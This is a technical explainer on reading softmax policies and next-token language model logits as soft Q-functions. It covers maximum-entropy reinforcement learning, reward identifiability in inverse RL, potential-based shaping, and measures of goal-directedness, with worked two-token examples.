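# Softmax policies and next-token predictors as implicit soft Q-functions

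## Policies, rewards and the maximum-entropy objective

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with agents acting step by step to collect reward. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. It turns raw scores into these probabilities with a function called the softmax. The same function appears in the solution to a reinforcement-learning problem in which the agent earns credit for randomness as well as for reward. In that solution, each raw score is the reward for an action now plus the best achievable future reward and randomness, a quantity known as the soft Q-function.

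Since about 2021, researchers have used this shared form to interpret a language model's scores as a soft Q-function, and have built methods for imitation, preference training and text generation on that interpretation. Some of their conclusions follow from algebra alone, while the rest depend on how the model got its scores. Telling them apart requires understanding the algebra first.

### States, actions and softmax policies

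At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r(s,a), and moves to a next state s'. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The states, actions, transitions and rewards together form a Markov decision process (MDP), where "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that affects what comes next.

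A common way to build a policy is to have a network output one unnormalized score per action, the logit, and to pass the logits through a softmax:

π(a|s) = exp(logit(a)/α) / Σ exp(logit(a')/α)

The sum runs over all available actions a', and α is the temperature. With two actions whose logits are 2 and 0, the higher-scoring action has probability 0.881 at temperature 1, 0.731 at temperature 2, and 0.982 at temperature 0.5. As long as the logits are finite, every action has a probability above zero, a property known as full support.

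### Text generation as a decision process

*Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (Guo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) and later *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) cast text generation in these terms. A token is a word or a fragment of one, from a fixed vocabulary. In the token MDP, the state is the text so far, including the prompt; the action is the next token; and the transition appends that token to the text. A special end-of-sequence token ends the episode, after which there is no more reward. A language model that predicts the next token from the preceding ones is already a policy in this process.

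Two features of the token MDP simplify the mathematics. First, the current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state. Second, each state contains its entire history, so two different continuations of a prompt never lead to the same state, and the states form a tree.

Guo and colleagues point out that in most applications the agent gets a single reward after the last token and zero before it, while choosing at every step among a very large number of tokens. It therefore needs some way to value the intermediate choices, which a Q-function provides. The ordinary Q-function of a policy is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following that policy.

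### Reward plus entropy

If reward is all that counts, some deterministic policy is always optimal: find the best action in each state and take it every time. Language models don't behave like that, and neither do people. The maximum-entropy objective makes randomness part of the goal. Entropy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), measures how spread out a policy's choices are in a state. It is zero when one action has probability 1, and log 2, or 0.693, for a fair choice between two. The agent maximizes the expected sum, over all steps, of

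r(s,a) + α × (entropy of π in s)

so that α, the temperature of the softmax, turns up again as the weight on entropy. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the optimal policy by starting at the last step and working backward, and for deterministic transitions the argument is short.

At the last step there is no future, and the agent chooses π to maximize Σ π(a|s) [r(s,a) − α log π(a|s)]. Define V(s) = α log Σ exp(r(s,a)/α). The expression to maximize then equals

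V(s) − α × KL(π ‖ p), where p(a) = exp((r(s,a) − V(s))/α)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Setting π equal to p therefore maximizes the agent's objective, and the maximum is V(s).

One step earlier, an action brings its own reward and leads to a state s' from which the best achievable total is V(s'). Put r(s,a) + V(s') where r(s,a) stood before, and the same argument goes through again, at this step and every step before it. That yields the soft Bellman equations:

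Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

with V equal to zero once the episode has ended. The last line is a softmax whose logits are the Q-values and whose temperature is α. V, the soft value, is a softened maximum. It lies somewhere between the largest Q-value and that value plus α log n, where n is the number of actions, and as α shrinks toward zero it approaches the plain maximum of ordinary reinforcement learning.

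Multiplying the optimal policy's probabilities along a whole sequence cancels the intermediate soft values and leaves exp((total reward − V(start))/α). The log-probability of a complete text is therefore its total reward divided by α, minus V(start)/α, which is constant for a given prompt.

### A two-step example

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, a and b, and every text is two tokens long. The reward comes with the second token and is 1 for aa and ab, 2 for ba and 0 for bb. Let α = 1.

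Working backward from the second token, we get V(a) = log(e¹ + e¹) = 1.693 and V(b) = log(e² + e⁰) = 2.127. The first token carries no reward, so these are also its Q-values, and the softmax gives P(a) = 0.393. After a, the two possible second tokens have equal rewards, so each has probability 0.5. After b, the Q-values are 2 and 0, so P(a) = 0.881.

| Text | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 0.197 |
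| ab | 1 | 0.197 |
| ba | 2 | 0.534 |
| bb | 0 | 0.072 |

The text ba is e times as probable as aa because its reward is larger by 1. This policy has an expected reward of 1.4621 and a total entropy of 1.1644, which sum to the soft value of the starting state, 2.6265. Always writing ba would score 2, all of it from reward. Tossing a fair coin for both tokens would score 2.386.

A softmax over ordinary Q-values would give a different answer. The best text beginning with a is worth 1 and the best beginning with b is worth 2, so P(a) would be only 0.269. The soft Q-value of a is higher than 1 because two equally good continuations follow it, and the objective rewards the entropy of the choice between them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) make the same distinction between their objective and the older practice of Boltzmann exploration,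 which adds randomness at the current step without seeking out states where the policy can later act randomly with little loss of reward.

Lowering the sampling temperature of a finished model is not, in general, the same as solving the objective at a lower α, because the Q-values include future entropy weighted by α and so depend on α themselves. Solving the example again with α = 0.1 lowers P(a) for the first token to about 0.0001, while α = 10 gives 0.499. Keeping the logits computed at α = 1 and dividing them by 0.1 when sampling gives 0.013 instead of 0.0001.

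### Where the equations come from

These ideas predate their use on text by more than a decade. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from the GPS traces of 25 cabs. They looked for the highest-entropy distribution over routes that matched the drivers' average use of different kinds of road and turn. On a deterministic road map, this gives each route a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, as in the two-token example.

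Their paper includes an example of why whole routes matter. Three routes lead from A to B with equal reward, and two of them share their opening stretch. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A softmax over ordinary Q-values gives one half to the separate route and one quarter to each of the others, because those two fork only after their shared stretch.

When an action's outcome is uncertain, weighting whole paths by exponentiated reward amounts to assuming that the agent can partly control luck. Levine shows that, at temperature 1, the future term in Q becomes log E[exp(V(s'))] instead of the expected value E[V(s')]. For example, a gamble with a 1% chance of reaching a state worth 10, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 0.1. The exponential version gives 5.4, so an agent using it would take very bad risks.

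Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed the problem by letting each action depend only on states already revealed, and gave the recursion for soft Q and soft V that later work uses. In their paper, "softmax" means the log-sum-exp in the formula for V, not the action probabilities. They also note that replacing the log-sum-exp with an ordinary maximum gives value iteration, the classical method for finding an optimal policy. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), develops the principle at length, and later papers commonly cite it for the softmax form of the optimal policy.

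The distinction makes no difference for text, because its transitions are deterministic. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the 2008 and 2010 models are identical in this case.

Haarnoja and colleagues applied the equations in deep learning under the name soft Q-learning, with an explicit α and with neural networks controlling simulated swimming and walking robots. Their version includes a discount factor γ, which shrinks future rewards so that endless tasks have finite returns. Language model tuning typically omits γ because texts end.

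### Staying close to a reference model

Developers rarely tune a language model toward maximum entropy as such, since a model rewarded for randomness over an entire vocabulary would drift toward gibberish. They penalize it for departing from a fixed reference model, π_ref, usually the model as it stood before the tuning began. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a model of people's preferences between responses, the quantity to maximize is the expected sum over tokens of

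r(s,a) − β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))

The subtracted term averages out to β times the KL divergence between the two models at each step. This looks like a new problem, but splitting the logarithm gives

[r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s)] − β log π(a|s)

and the final term, on average, is β times the entropy of π. So the KL-penalized objective is the maximum-entropy objective with temperature β and with β log π_ref added to the reward. Rafailov and colleagues write it in exactly this form. Every token carries a reward of β log π_ref, and the last token also carries the score from the preference model. All the soft Bellman equations hold as before, provided that Q includes the extra term:

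Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s')

The solution assigns each complete text the reference model's probability times exp(total reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A large β keeps the tuned model close to the reference, whereas a large α in the plain objective pushes the policy toward a uniform distribution over complete texts.

In the two-token example, suppose that the reference model opens with a 90% of the time and picks its second token with equal probability. With β = 1 and the same four rewards, the tuned policy opens with a with probability 0.854, up from 0.393 under a uniform reference. The rewards still favor b, which keeps the probability below 0.9, but the reference's bias toward a is stronger. The resulting logits strongly favor a, but we need to know π_ref to tell how much of that preference came from the reward.

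### Next-token training as imitation

The policies so far were derived from a reward. Developers instead pretrain a language model by adjusting the network to raise the sum of log π(next token | preceding text) over a large body of text. This is maximum likelihood estimation, which Guo and colleagues describe as the predominant way to train text generators.

In reinforcement learning, next-token training is known as behavioral cloning. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) defines behavioral cloning as maximizing the probability of an expert's actions under the learned policy, which turns imitation into ordinary supervised learning. Next-token training fits this definition exactly if we treat the writers of the training text as the experts and their tokens as the actions. It also shares the known weakness of behavioral cloning, which is that a small error takes the learner into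 states the expert never visited, where its next error is likely to be larger. When a language model produces an odd token, that token becomes part of the text it must continue.

This procedure uses no reward. Guo and colleagues interpret a logit as a Q-value, the best achievable future reward, only once training against a reward has reached its optimum. A model trained only to imitate text uses the same softmax but has not had that training. To ask whether its logits are Q-values for some reward, and which one, we have to run the soft Bellman equations in reverse, from Q-values to rewards.

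Inverse reinforcement learning is the general study of that direction, inferring a reward function from behavior assumed to be optimal or nearly so. Ziebart and colleagues call this problem ill-posed, because a reward of zero everywhere makes any behavior optimal under the ordinary objective, without an entropy term. Adding the entropy term rules out that case, since with zero reward the only optimal policy spreads its probability evenly over all complete sequences, but much ambiguity remains. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), some of the rewards that fit the same behavior differ in ways that never affect the optimal policy, while others would lead to different actions, though perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026),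 which applies the method to large populations of interacting agents, also starts from the premise that observed behavior generally does not determine a unique reward.

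## What a softmax policy's logits determine

To recover a reward from a policy, we first need its Q-values. Getting from Q-values to rewards is the easy part. Rearranging the soft Bellman equation for Q gives

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s')

and V(s') depends only on the Q-values in s'. Garg and colleagues named this formula the inverse soft Bellman operator. Each Q-function yields exactly one reward. The converse also holds in the token MDP, where Rafailov and colleagues prove that no two rewards share an optimal Q-function. Their proof works backward from the ends of texts, and it relies on the fact that a text never returns to an earlier state.

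Getting from the policy to Q-values is where information goes missing. If we divide the softmax probabilities of two actions in the same state and take the logarithm, we get

α log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

The policy therefore determines the differences between Q-values within a state, but not their absolute level. In the two-step example, once the first token is *b*, the second is *a* with probability 0.881 and *b* with probability 0.119. The log of the ratio of these probabilities is 2, which is the difference between the rewards of *ba* and *bb*. Logits of 2 and 0 produce these probabilities, and so do logits of 7 and 5.

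Next-token training doesn't determine the level of a state's logits, because it scores only the probabilities. Adding any constant to all the logits of a state leaves the likelihood of the training text unchanged. If we treat a trained network's raw logits as Q-values, we get one definite reward, but part of it comes from constants that have no effect on the model's behavior.

### The free constants as potential-based shaping

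Suppose we add a constant c(s) to every logit in state s, with a different constant for each state if we like. The soft value V(s) also rises by c(s), and the policy stays the same. Applying the inverse soft Bellman operator to the shifted logits gives a new reward:

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s) − c(s')

For instance, adding 3 to both logits in the state where the text so far is "a" raises the reward for either second token from 1 to 4 and lowers the reward for writing "a" from 0 to −3. The two changes cancel over the whole text, so the choice of first token is unaffected.

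This is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* for ordinary reinforcement learning, without an entropy term. It adds Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition from s to s', or γΦ(s') − Φ(s) with a discount factor γ, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. In the formula above, Φ is −c. Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so a developer can use it to reward an agent for visible progress. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner receiving shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that instead starts with suitably offset Q-values.

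So shaping never changes which policy is optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves that a maximum-entropy policy determines its reward up to shaping and one other kind of change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of a random transition while preserving the average. Text has no random transitions, so shaping is the only change to the reward that leaves the policy the same.

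An ordinary optimal policy reveals much less. In the two-step example it always writes ba, so we know that ba has the highest reward, but the rewards of the other three texts could be 1.99 or −50. The maximum-entropy policy writes each of the four texts some of the time, and how often it writes each one reveals the gaps between their rewards.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write the whole set of solutions in one formula. Without discounting and with certain transitions, it becomes

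r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − v(s')

where v is any function of the state, and turns out to be the soft value function of the resulting reward. They also explain the ambiguity by counting. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one per state. The two-step example has six token rewards and three states in which the agent chooses, so the policy supplies three numbers and leaves three constants free.

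*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to fixed-length tasks with very general state and action spaces. In these tasks, two rewards produce the same behavior exactly when they differ by shaping whose potential is zero after the last step, or by changes at states or actions that the policy has zero probability of reaching.

### The two-step example in reverse

The simplest choice is v = 0 everywhere, which makes the reward for each token α log π(a|s). With α = 1, this is just the token's log-probability. Applied to the policy from the two-step example, it gives:

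| Text | Original rewards for the two tokens | Recovered rewards for the two tokens | Original total | Recovered total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 and 1 | −0.9334 and −0.6931 | 1 | −1.6265 |
| ab | 0 and 1 | −0.9334 and −0.6931 | 1 | −1.6265 |
| ba | 0 and 2 | −0.4996 and −0.1269 | 2 | −0.6265 |
| bb | 0 and 0 | −0.4996 and −2.1269 | 0 | −2.6265 |

Every total equals the original minus 2.6265, the soft value of the starting state. The totals therefore preserve the ranking of the four texts and the exact gaps between them. The same is true for texts of any length, because the intermediate values of v cancel and leave only those at the start and the end.

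The recovered reward does not preserve how the original reward was placed on individual tokens. Originally, neither first token earned anything. In the recovered reward, opening with *a* earns 0.43 less than opening with *b*, because the log-probability already reflects what each opening leads to. The soft value of every next state is zero under this reward, so an agent that looks only one token ahead does as well as one that plans to the end. Cao and colleagues make a related argument that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume a short-sighted demonstrator.

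We could instead require all the reward to arrive with the last token, as in the original problem. Setting the earlier rewards to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula gives v(s') = v(s) + α log π(a|s), so the constant at the start determines all the others. An observed policy can't be evidence for or against this assumption, because moving each sequence's total reward to its last token doesn't change the behavior.

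### Scale and temperature

If we multiply every reward by 10 and raise α from 1 to 10, every Q-value and soft value also grows tenfold. The softmax divides the Q-values by α, so the policy doesn't change. For example, an agent with a temperature of 10 that values the four texts at 10, 10, 20 and 0 writes just like the original agent. We can recover only the ratio of reward to temperature from an agent's output, so we can't tell whether its rewards are larger or its temperature is lower.

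Under the ordinary objective, multiplying the reward by a positive number never changes the optimal policy, but with an entropy term and a fixed temperature α, doubling the rewards makes the policy concentrate more on the best texts. Cao and colleagues treat the temperature as known, so their theorems recover the scale of the reward.

Complete texts for one prompt have the same ranking whatever the temperature α, since dividing all their totals by the same positive number preserves their order. The temperature matters when combining the recovered reward with another quantity, such as a length penalty, because the right relative weight depends on α.

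We have also assumed that the probabilities came from the maximum-entropy objective. If we instead treat them as a softmax over ordinary Q-values and set the total for bb to 0, ba is still worth 2, but aa and ab are worth 1.566 rather than 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that both kinds of policy determine their rewards up to the same transformations. But the two inversions yield different rewards, and we cannot tell from the probabilities alone which inversion to use.

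### Choice probabilities in econometrics

Economists met the same problem earlier, in models of people whose choices affect their later choices. In these models, each option has a utility plus a random component that the economist cannot observe. Under a standard assumption about the random components, the choice probabilities are a softmax of "conditional valuation functions", which correspond to soft Q-values.

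*Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (Hotz and Miller, 1993) showed that these valuations are often easy to compute from the probabilities of later choices, which reduces the work of estimating the model. *A Simulation Estimator for Dynamic Models of Discrete Choice*, by Hotz, Miller and colleagues, describes the underlying result as a one-to-one mapping between valuations and choice probabilities. With a softmax, the mapping is one-to-one only after we fix a baseline in each state.

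One common baseline sets the utility of one option to zero in every state. Suppose we do this for token b in the two-step example. Working backward from the second token, we get a reward of 1 for opening with a, a reward of 2 for writing a after b, and zero for everything else. The totals for aa, ab, ba and bb are 1, 1, 2 and 0, as in the original, although the reward for aa has moved from its second token to its first. The totals match because the original total for bb happened to be zero, as the baseline requires. If all four texts had been worth 5 more, the policy would have been the same, so we would have recovered the same totals, each 5 too low.

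### What pins the constants down

To find the constants from behavior, we need to separate an agent's immediate reward from the value it expects later. Cao and colleagues prove that observing a policy for the same reward in a second setting can do this, if the settings differ enough in their transitions or discount factors. Each policy gives one set of equations, and subtracting one set from the other eliminates the shared reward, leaving linear equations in the two soft value functions. If the solutions to these equations differ only by constants, the reward is known up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping, where identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first setting and another in the second can produce the same new reward in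 both.

In the two-step example, a second writer with the same token rewards but a discount factor of zero would care only about the current token. Both first tokens have a reward of zero, so this writer would choose a first with probability 0.5, while the original writer does so with probability 0.393. The second writer's even split shows that the two first tokens have equal rewards, so the original writer's preference for b must come entirely from the future, and V(a) must be 0.434 below V(b). The rewards are then determined except for one constant shared by all first tokens and another shared by all second tokens, and neither constant can favor one of these texts over another.

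Restrictions on the reward can also help identify it. Cao and colleagues study tasks of a fixed length in which the reward for an action doesn't depend on the time. The agent's behavior in a given state still changes as the end approaches, and comparing its choices at different times can reveal the reward up to a constant. This works only if every state can be reached in some common number of steps. That rules out text, because a state containing five tokens can only occur after five steps.

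Suppose the reward depends on the current state but not on the action. If transitions are deterministic, this reward can be recovered up to a constant only if all states are connected through a chain of pairs, where both states in each pair can directly follow the same state. In a tree of texts, two states form such a pair only if they differ in just their last token, so a chain can connect only the one-token continuations of a single text.

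For text, rewards that differ only by a constant can produce different policies. Adding the same amount to every reward does not change the policy in the endless tasks that Cao and colleagues mainly study. But when the agent can choose when to stop, adding 1 to the reward for every token changes the policy by favoring longer texts.

### Which uses of the reward survive

Some uses of a reward don't require finding the constants. Skalse and colleagues compare the ambiguity a data source leaves in the reward with the ambiguity that doesn't matter for a given application. If the goal is to compute an optimal policy in the same environment, shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, so any reward recovered from a maximum-entropy policy will work.

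Using the reward in a different environment is riskier. Suppose that texts in the two-step example now end after one token. With the original reward, both tokens are worth zero and the best policy picks each half the time. With the log-probability reward, the best policy still picks *a* only 39.3% of the time, because that reward includes the value of continuations that no longer exist. The same change of environment that could have revealed the constants also makes the wrong constants lead to the wrong behavior. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger negative result for rewards that depend on the next state as well as the action. Wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old, a reward that fits the original data perfectly can have any expected value.

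The logits determine how the totals of two complete texts compare, but only if the texts share a prompt and the value at the end is fixed. Each complete text is its own final state in the token MDP, so if the final values were free, we could add a different amount to every text's total without affecting the policy. The convention that V is zero after the end-of-sequence token prevents this. The logits do not determine how unfinished texts compare, even for a single prompt, because each total still includes the constant for the state where the text stops.

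Comparing rewards by log-probability is unreliable across prompts because v at the start can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose a second prompt also allows four two-token texts, each with a reward of 3. The policy writes each with probability 0.25, a log-probability of −1.386. Under the first prompt, the text ba has a higher log-probability, −0.627, even though its reward is only 2. Rafailov and colleagues rely on the same cancellation when they model people's preferences between two responses, where the starting value drops out only because both responses begin from the same prompt. Measuring log-probabilities relative to a reference model, as they do, does not remove this limitation.

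## Why every full-support policy is optimal for some reward

The policy in the two-step example came from a reward, but the inversion didn't depend on that. If we take any policy with full support and use its log-probabilities, multiplied by the temperature, as rewards, the policy is optimal for those rewards under the maximum-entropy objective, or "soft-optimal" for short. This holds at every temperature, whether transitions are random or deterministic. So we can't infer where a full-support policy came from by knowing that it is soft-optimal for some reward.

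### The proof

Take a policy π with full support and set r(s,a) = α log π(a|s). Now let an agent follow some other policy μ. In each state it visits, its expected reward plus α times its entropy is

Σ μ(a|s) [α log π(a|s) − α log μ(a|s)] = −α × KL(μ ‖ π)

This is never positive, and it is zero only if μ and π agree in that state. The agent's total is the expected sum of these terms over the states it visits, so following π gives a total of zero, and any policy that reaches a state where it differs from π gives a lower total. This holds from any starting state, so π is the unique soft-optimal policy and the soft value is zero everywhere.

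The transitions affect only which states the agent visits, and a discount factor only shrinks the later terms, so neither can make a negative term positive. The sums must be finite, which holds for texts that end and for endless tasks with discounting.

Under the log-probability rewards for the two-step example, the original policy scores zero, tossing a fair coin for both tokens scores −0.240, and always writing ba scores −0.627. Each score is 2.6265 lower than in the original problem.

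The log-probability reward is the v = 0 case of the formula from Cao and colleagues. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes all the other rewards relative to this one.

### Dice, untrained networks and word counts

A fair die is soft-optimal at α = 1 for a reward of log(1/6), or −1.79, on every face. Because the rewards are equal, the optimal policy is the one with the most entropy, which is the uniform distribution. A die loaded to land on six half the time and on each other face 10% of the time is soft-optimal for a reward that is log 5, or 1.61, higher for six than for any other face. The weight in the loaded die fully explains the extra sixes, and the reward adds nothing to that explanation.

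An untrained language model has random weights, but its softmax still gives every token a positive probability. The model is therefore uniquely soft-optimal when the reward is its own log-probabilities. Different random weights give a different policy and a different reward, and neither depends on any data.

A word-frequency model picks each word as often as it occurs in some collection of text, regardless of the words before it. If "the" makes up 5% of the collection and "walrus" one word in a million, their rewards are −3.0 and −13.8 in every context. If "the" is the most common word, the three-word text with the highest total reward is "the the the".

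Trained and untrained language models both pass this test, so passing it can't be evidence of anything a model learned in training.

### How far ahead the agent looks

Behavior also leaves open whether the agent plans. Suppose that we keep the second-token rewards of the two-step example (1 for aa and ab, 2 for ba, 0 for bb) and change the discount factor γ, which multiplies the soft value of the next state. By adjusting the rewards for the first token, we can keep the policy exactly the same:

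| Discount factor | Reward for opening with a | Reward for opening with b | Probability of opening with a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.393 |
| 0.5 | 0.847 | 1.063 | 0.393 |
| 0 | 1.693 | 2.127 | 0.393 |

The agent with γ = 1 receives zero reward for its first token and chooses it entirely for what can follow, while the agent with γ = 0 ignores what can follow. Both agents still produce each text with the same probability. Log-probability rewards need no adjustment for γ, because every soft value is zero and multiplying it by γ changes nothing.

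In the previous section, comparing two discount factors helped identify the reward, but only because we knew both factors and knew that the reward was the same. From a single policy, we can't tell a far-sighted agent from a short-sighted one with different rewards. We can read a language model's logits as the value of everything up to the end of the text, but that isn't evidence that the network computes anything about later tokens. Such evidence has to come from elsewhere, for instance from the network's internal workings.

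### Without the entropy term

Under the ordinary objective, a policy that randomizes is optimal only if all the actions it uses tie. If it has full support, every action must tie in every state, and then every other policy is optimal too. For the two-step policy, all four texts would need the same total reward, so a policy that always writes bb would be just as good.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterized the set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal in the ordinary sense. Martin notes in lecture slides on their method that this set always includes the all-zero reward.

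The entropy term breaks ties between policies, so each reward has exactly one optimal policy. A match between a policy and its log-probability reward is less impressive than this uniqueness suggests, because we chose the reward after seeing the policy and could have done the same for any other full-support policy.

### Greedy and truncated sampling

The softmax guarantees full support, but developers often alter its probabilities before sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95. Each method gives some tokens probability zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no finite reward makes the altered policy soft-optimal. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement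 Learning* (2023) explains more generally that the entropy term forces the optimal policy to assign every action a nonzero probability.

The theorem still holds if we treat the discarded tokens as unavailable, but the recovered rewards then change even for texts the sampler can still produce. Suppose the sampler in the two-step example drops any token with a probability below 0.2. This removes only bb, which raises the probability of ba from 0.534 to 0.607 and leaves aa at 0.197. The recovered reward gap between ba and aa grows from 1 to 1.127.

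Full support doesn't guarantee that the recovered reward is the agent's own, either. An epsilon-greedy agent usually takes the action it values most and otherwise picks at random. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that such a policy reveals only which action is best. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9 and 0 to the agent, and it picks at random 30% of the time. Their probabilities are then 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The log-probability reward at α = 1 is 2.08 higher for the best action than for the other two, and it is the same for those two even though the agent values one of them 9 more than the other. The policy is soft-optimal for this reward, even though the agent has never maximized reward plus entropy.

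### From "soft-optimal for r" to "pursues r"

It is tempting to argue that a model is soft-optimal for r and therefore pursues r. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. The model's policy has full support.
2. Every policy with full support is soft-optimal for some reward r.
3. The model arrives at its policy by maximizing r plus entropy.
4. If circumstances changed, the model would therefore change its behavior in whatever way maximizes r plus entropy.

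A softmax gives every action positive probability, so the model's policy has full support, and the theorem guarantees a reward r for which that policy is optimal. This doesn't show that the model maximizes r. The theorem also gives a reward for a loaded die that can land on any face, and the die plainly isn't maximizing it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this gap for people. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, the process that turns rewards into behavior, including any biases and mistakes. They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the policy. So behavior alone cannot rule out any reward. Maximizing reward plus entropy is one possible planner, and we have to assume it to recover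 even the limited information about rewards that the logits contain.

More observation doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a planner and a reward, and show that some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

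- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else

The log-probability construction closely resembles the pair whose planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Both encode the policy in the reward, and the planner only recovers it. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that reversing the signs of both planner and reward gives the same behavior with almost the same complexity, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

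Their further claim, that a realistic account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, is less secure. They argue that a realistic account would have to include many details about human biases, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. But they offer this as a conjecture, and their measure of simplicity depends on the choice of programming language. The basic ambiguity depends on neither the conjecture nor that choice. They conclude that an observer must bring in "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behavior.

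Suppose that someone rewires the keyboard in the two-step example so that, for the first token only, the a key types b and the b key types a. An agent that knows this and maximizes the original rewards will press a with probability 0.607 instead of 0.393, so that its texts stay the same. An agent rewarded with the log-probabilities of its keystrokes will still press a with probability 0.393, and so will a fixed table of probabilities that maximizes nothing. Only the first agent adapts to the change, although all three behaved identically before it.

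### Making the claim testable

If we limit which rewards are allowed, a policy may not be soft-optimal for any of them. Suppose the reward in the two-step example can depend only on how many times b appears in the finished text. Then ab and ba have equal rewards, so a soft-optimal policy must give them equal probabilities. The policy in the example gives them probabilities 0.197 and 0.534, so no reward of this kind fits it at any temperature.

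A second environment helps pin down the reward and also makes the claim testable, because the theorem from Cao and colleagues allows that no reward may fit both policies. With n states and k actions, the two policies have 2n(k − 1) independent probabilities, but a shared reward has only nk adjustable values, so with more than two actions, most pairs of policies fit no shared reward. A failure to find one could still come from assuming the wrong planner, temperature or discount factor, rather than from the agent lacking a stable reward.

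We could also fit a reward to behavior in some situations and use it to predict behavior in others. The log-probability reward can't do this, because it is undefined wherever we haven't observed the policy. A reward that correctly predicts new behavior has to capture some regularity that the observed probabilities alone don't.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn prediction into a measure. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behavior. Given a utility function U, which plays the part of the reward, they compute the soft-optimal policy for U at every temperature, including negative ones that minimize U. They choose the temperature that best predicts the observed policy π, and score the prediction against uniform guessing:

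MEG(π) = max over temperatures of E[Σ (log π_soft(a|s) − log(1/n))]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, π_soft is the soft-optimal policy, n is the number of available actions, and the expectation is over the behavior of π. For example, suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and walks toward it 80% of the time. The best soft-optimal prediction also gives walking toward the cheese a probability of 0.8, for an average log-probability of −0.50. Giving each direction a probability of 0.5 yields −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and so does a mouse that always avoids it. A mouse that chooses at random scores zero.

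Searching over temperatures makes the score independent of the utility function's scale. When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score across a class of candidate utility functions.

One test of the measure used a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. As the agent acted at random more often, from 10% to 90% of the time, the highest score found for any utility function over positions fell from 26.1 to 0.09. In another experiment, enlarging the goal from one square to four lowered the optimal agent's score for the true reward from 37.8 to 18.9, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. Its score with an unknown utility function stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares. With one goal square, the search over unknown functions found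 a score of 34.3, below the 37.8 for the true reward, even though that reward was also a function of position. The search relies on training a neural network and guarantees only a lower bound.

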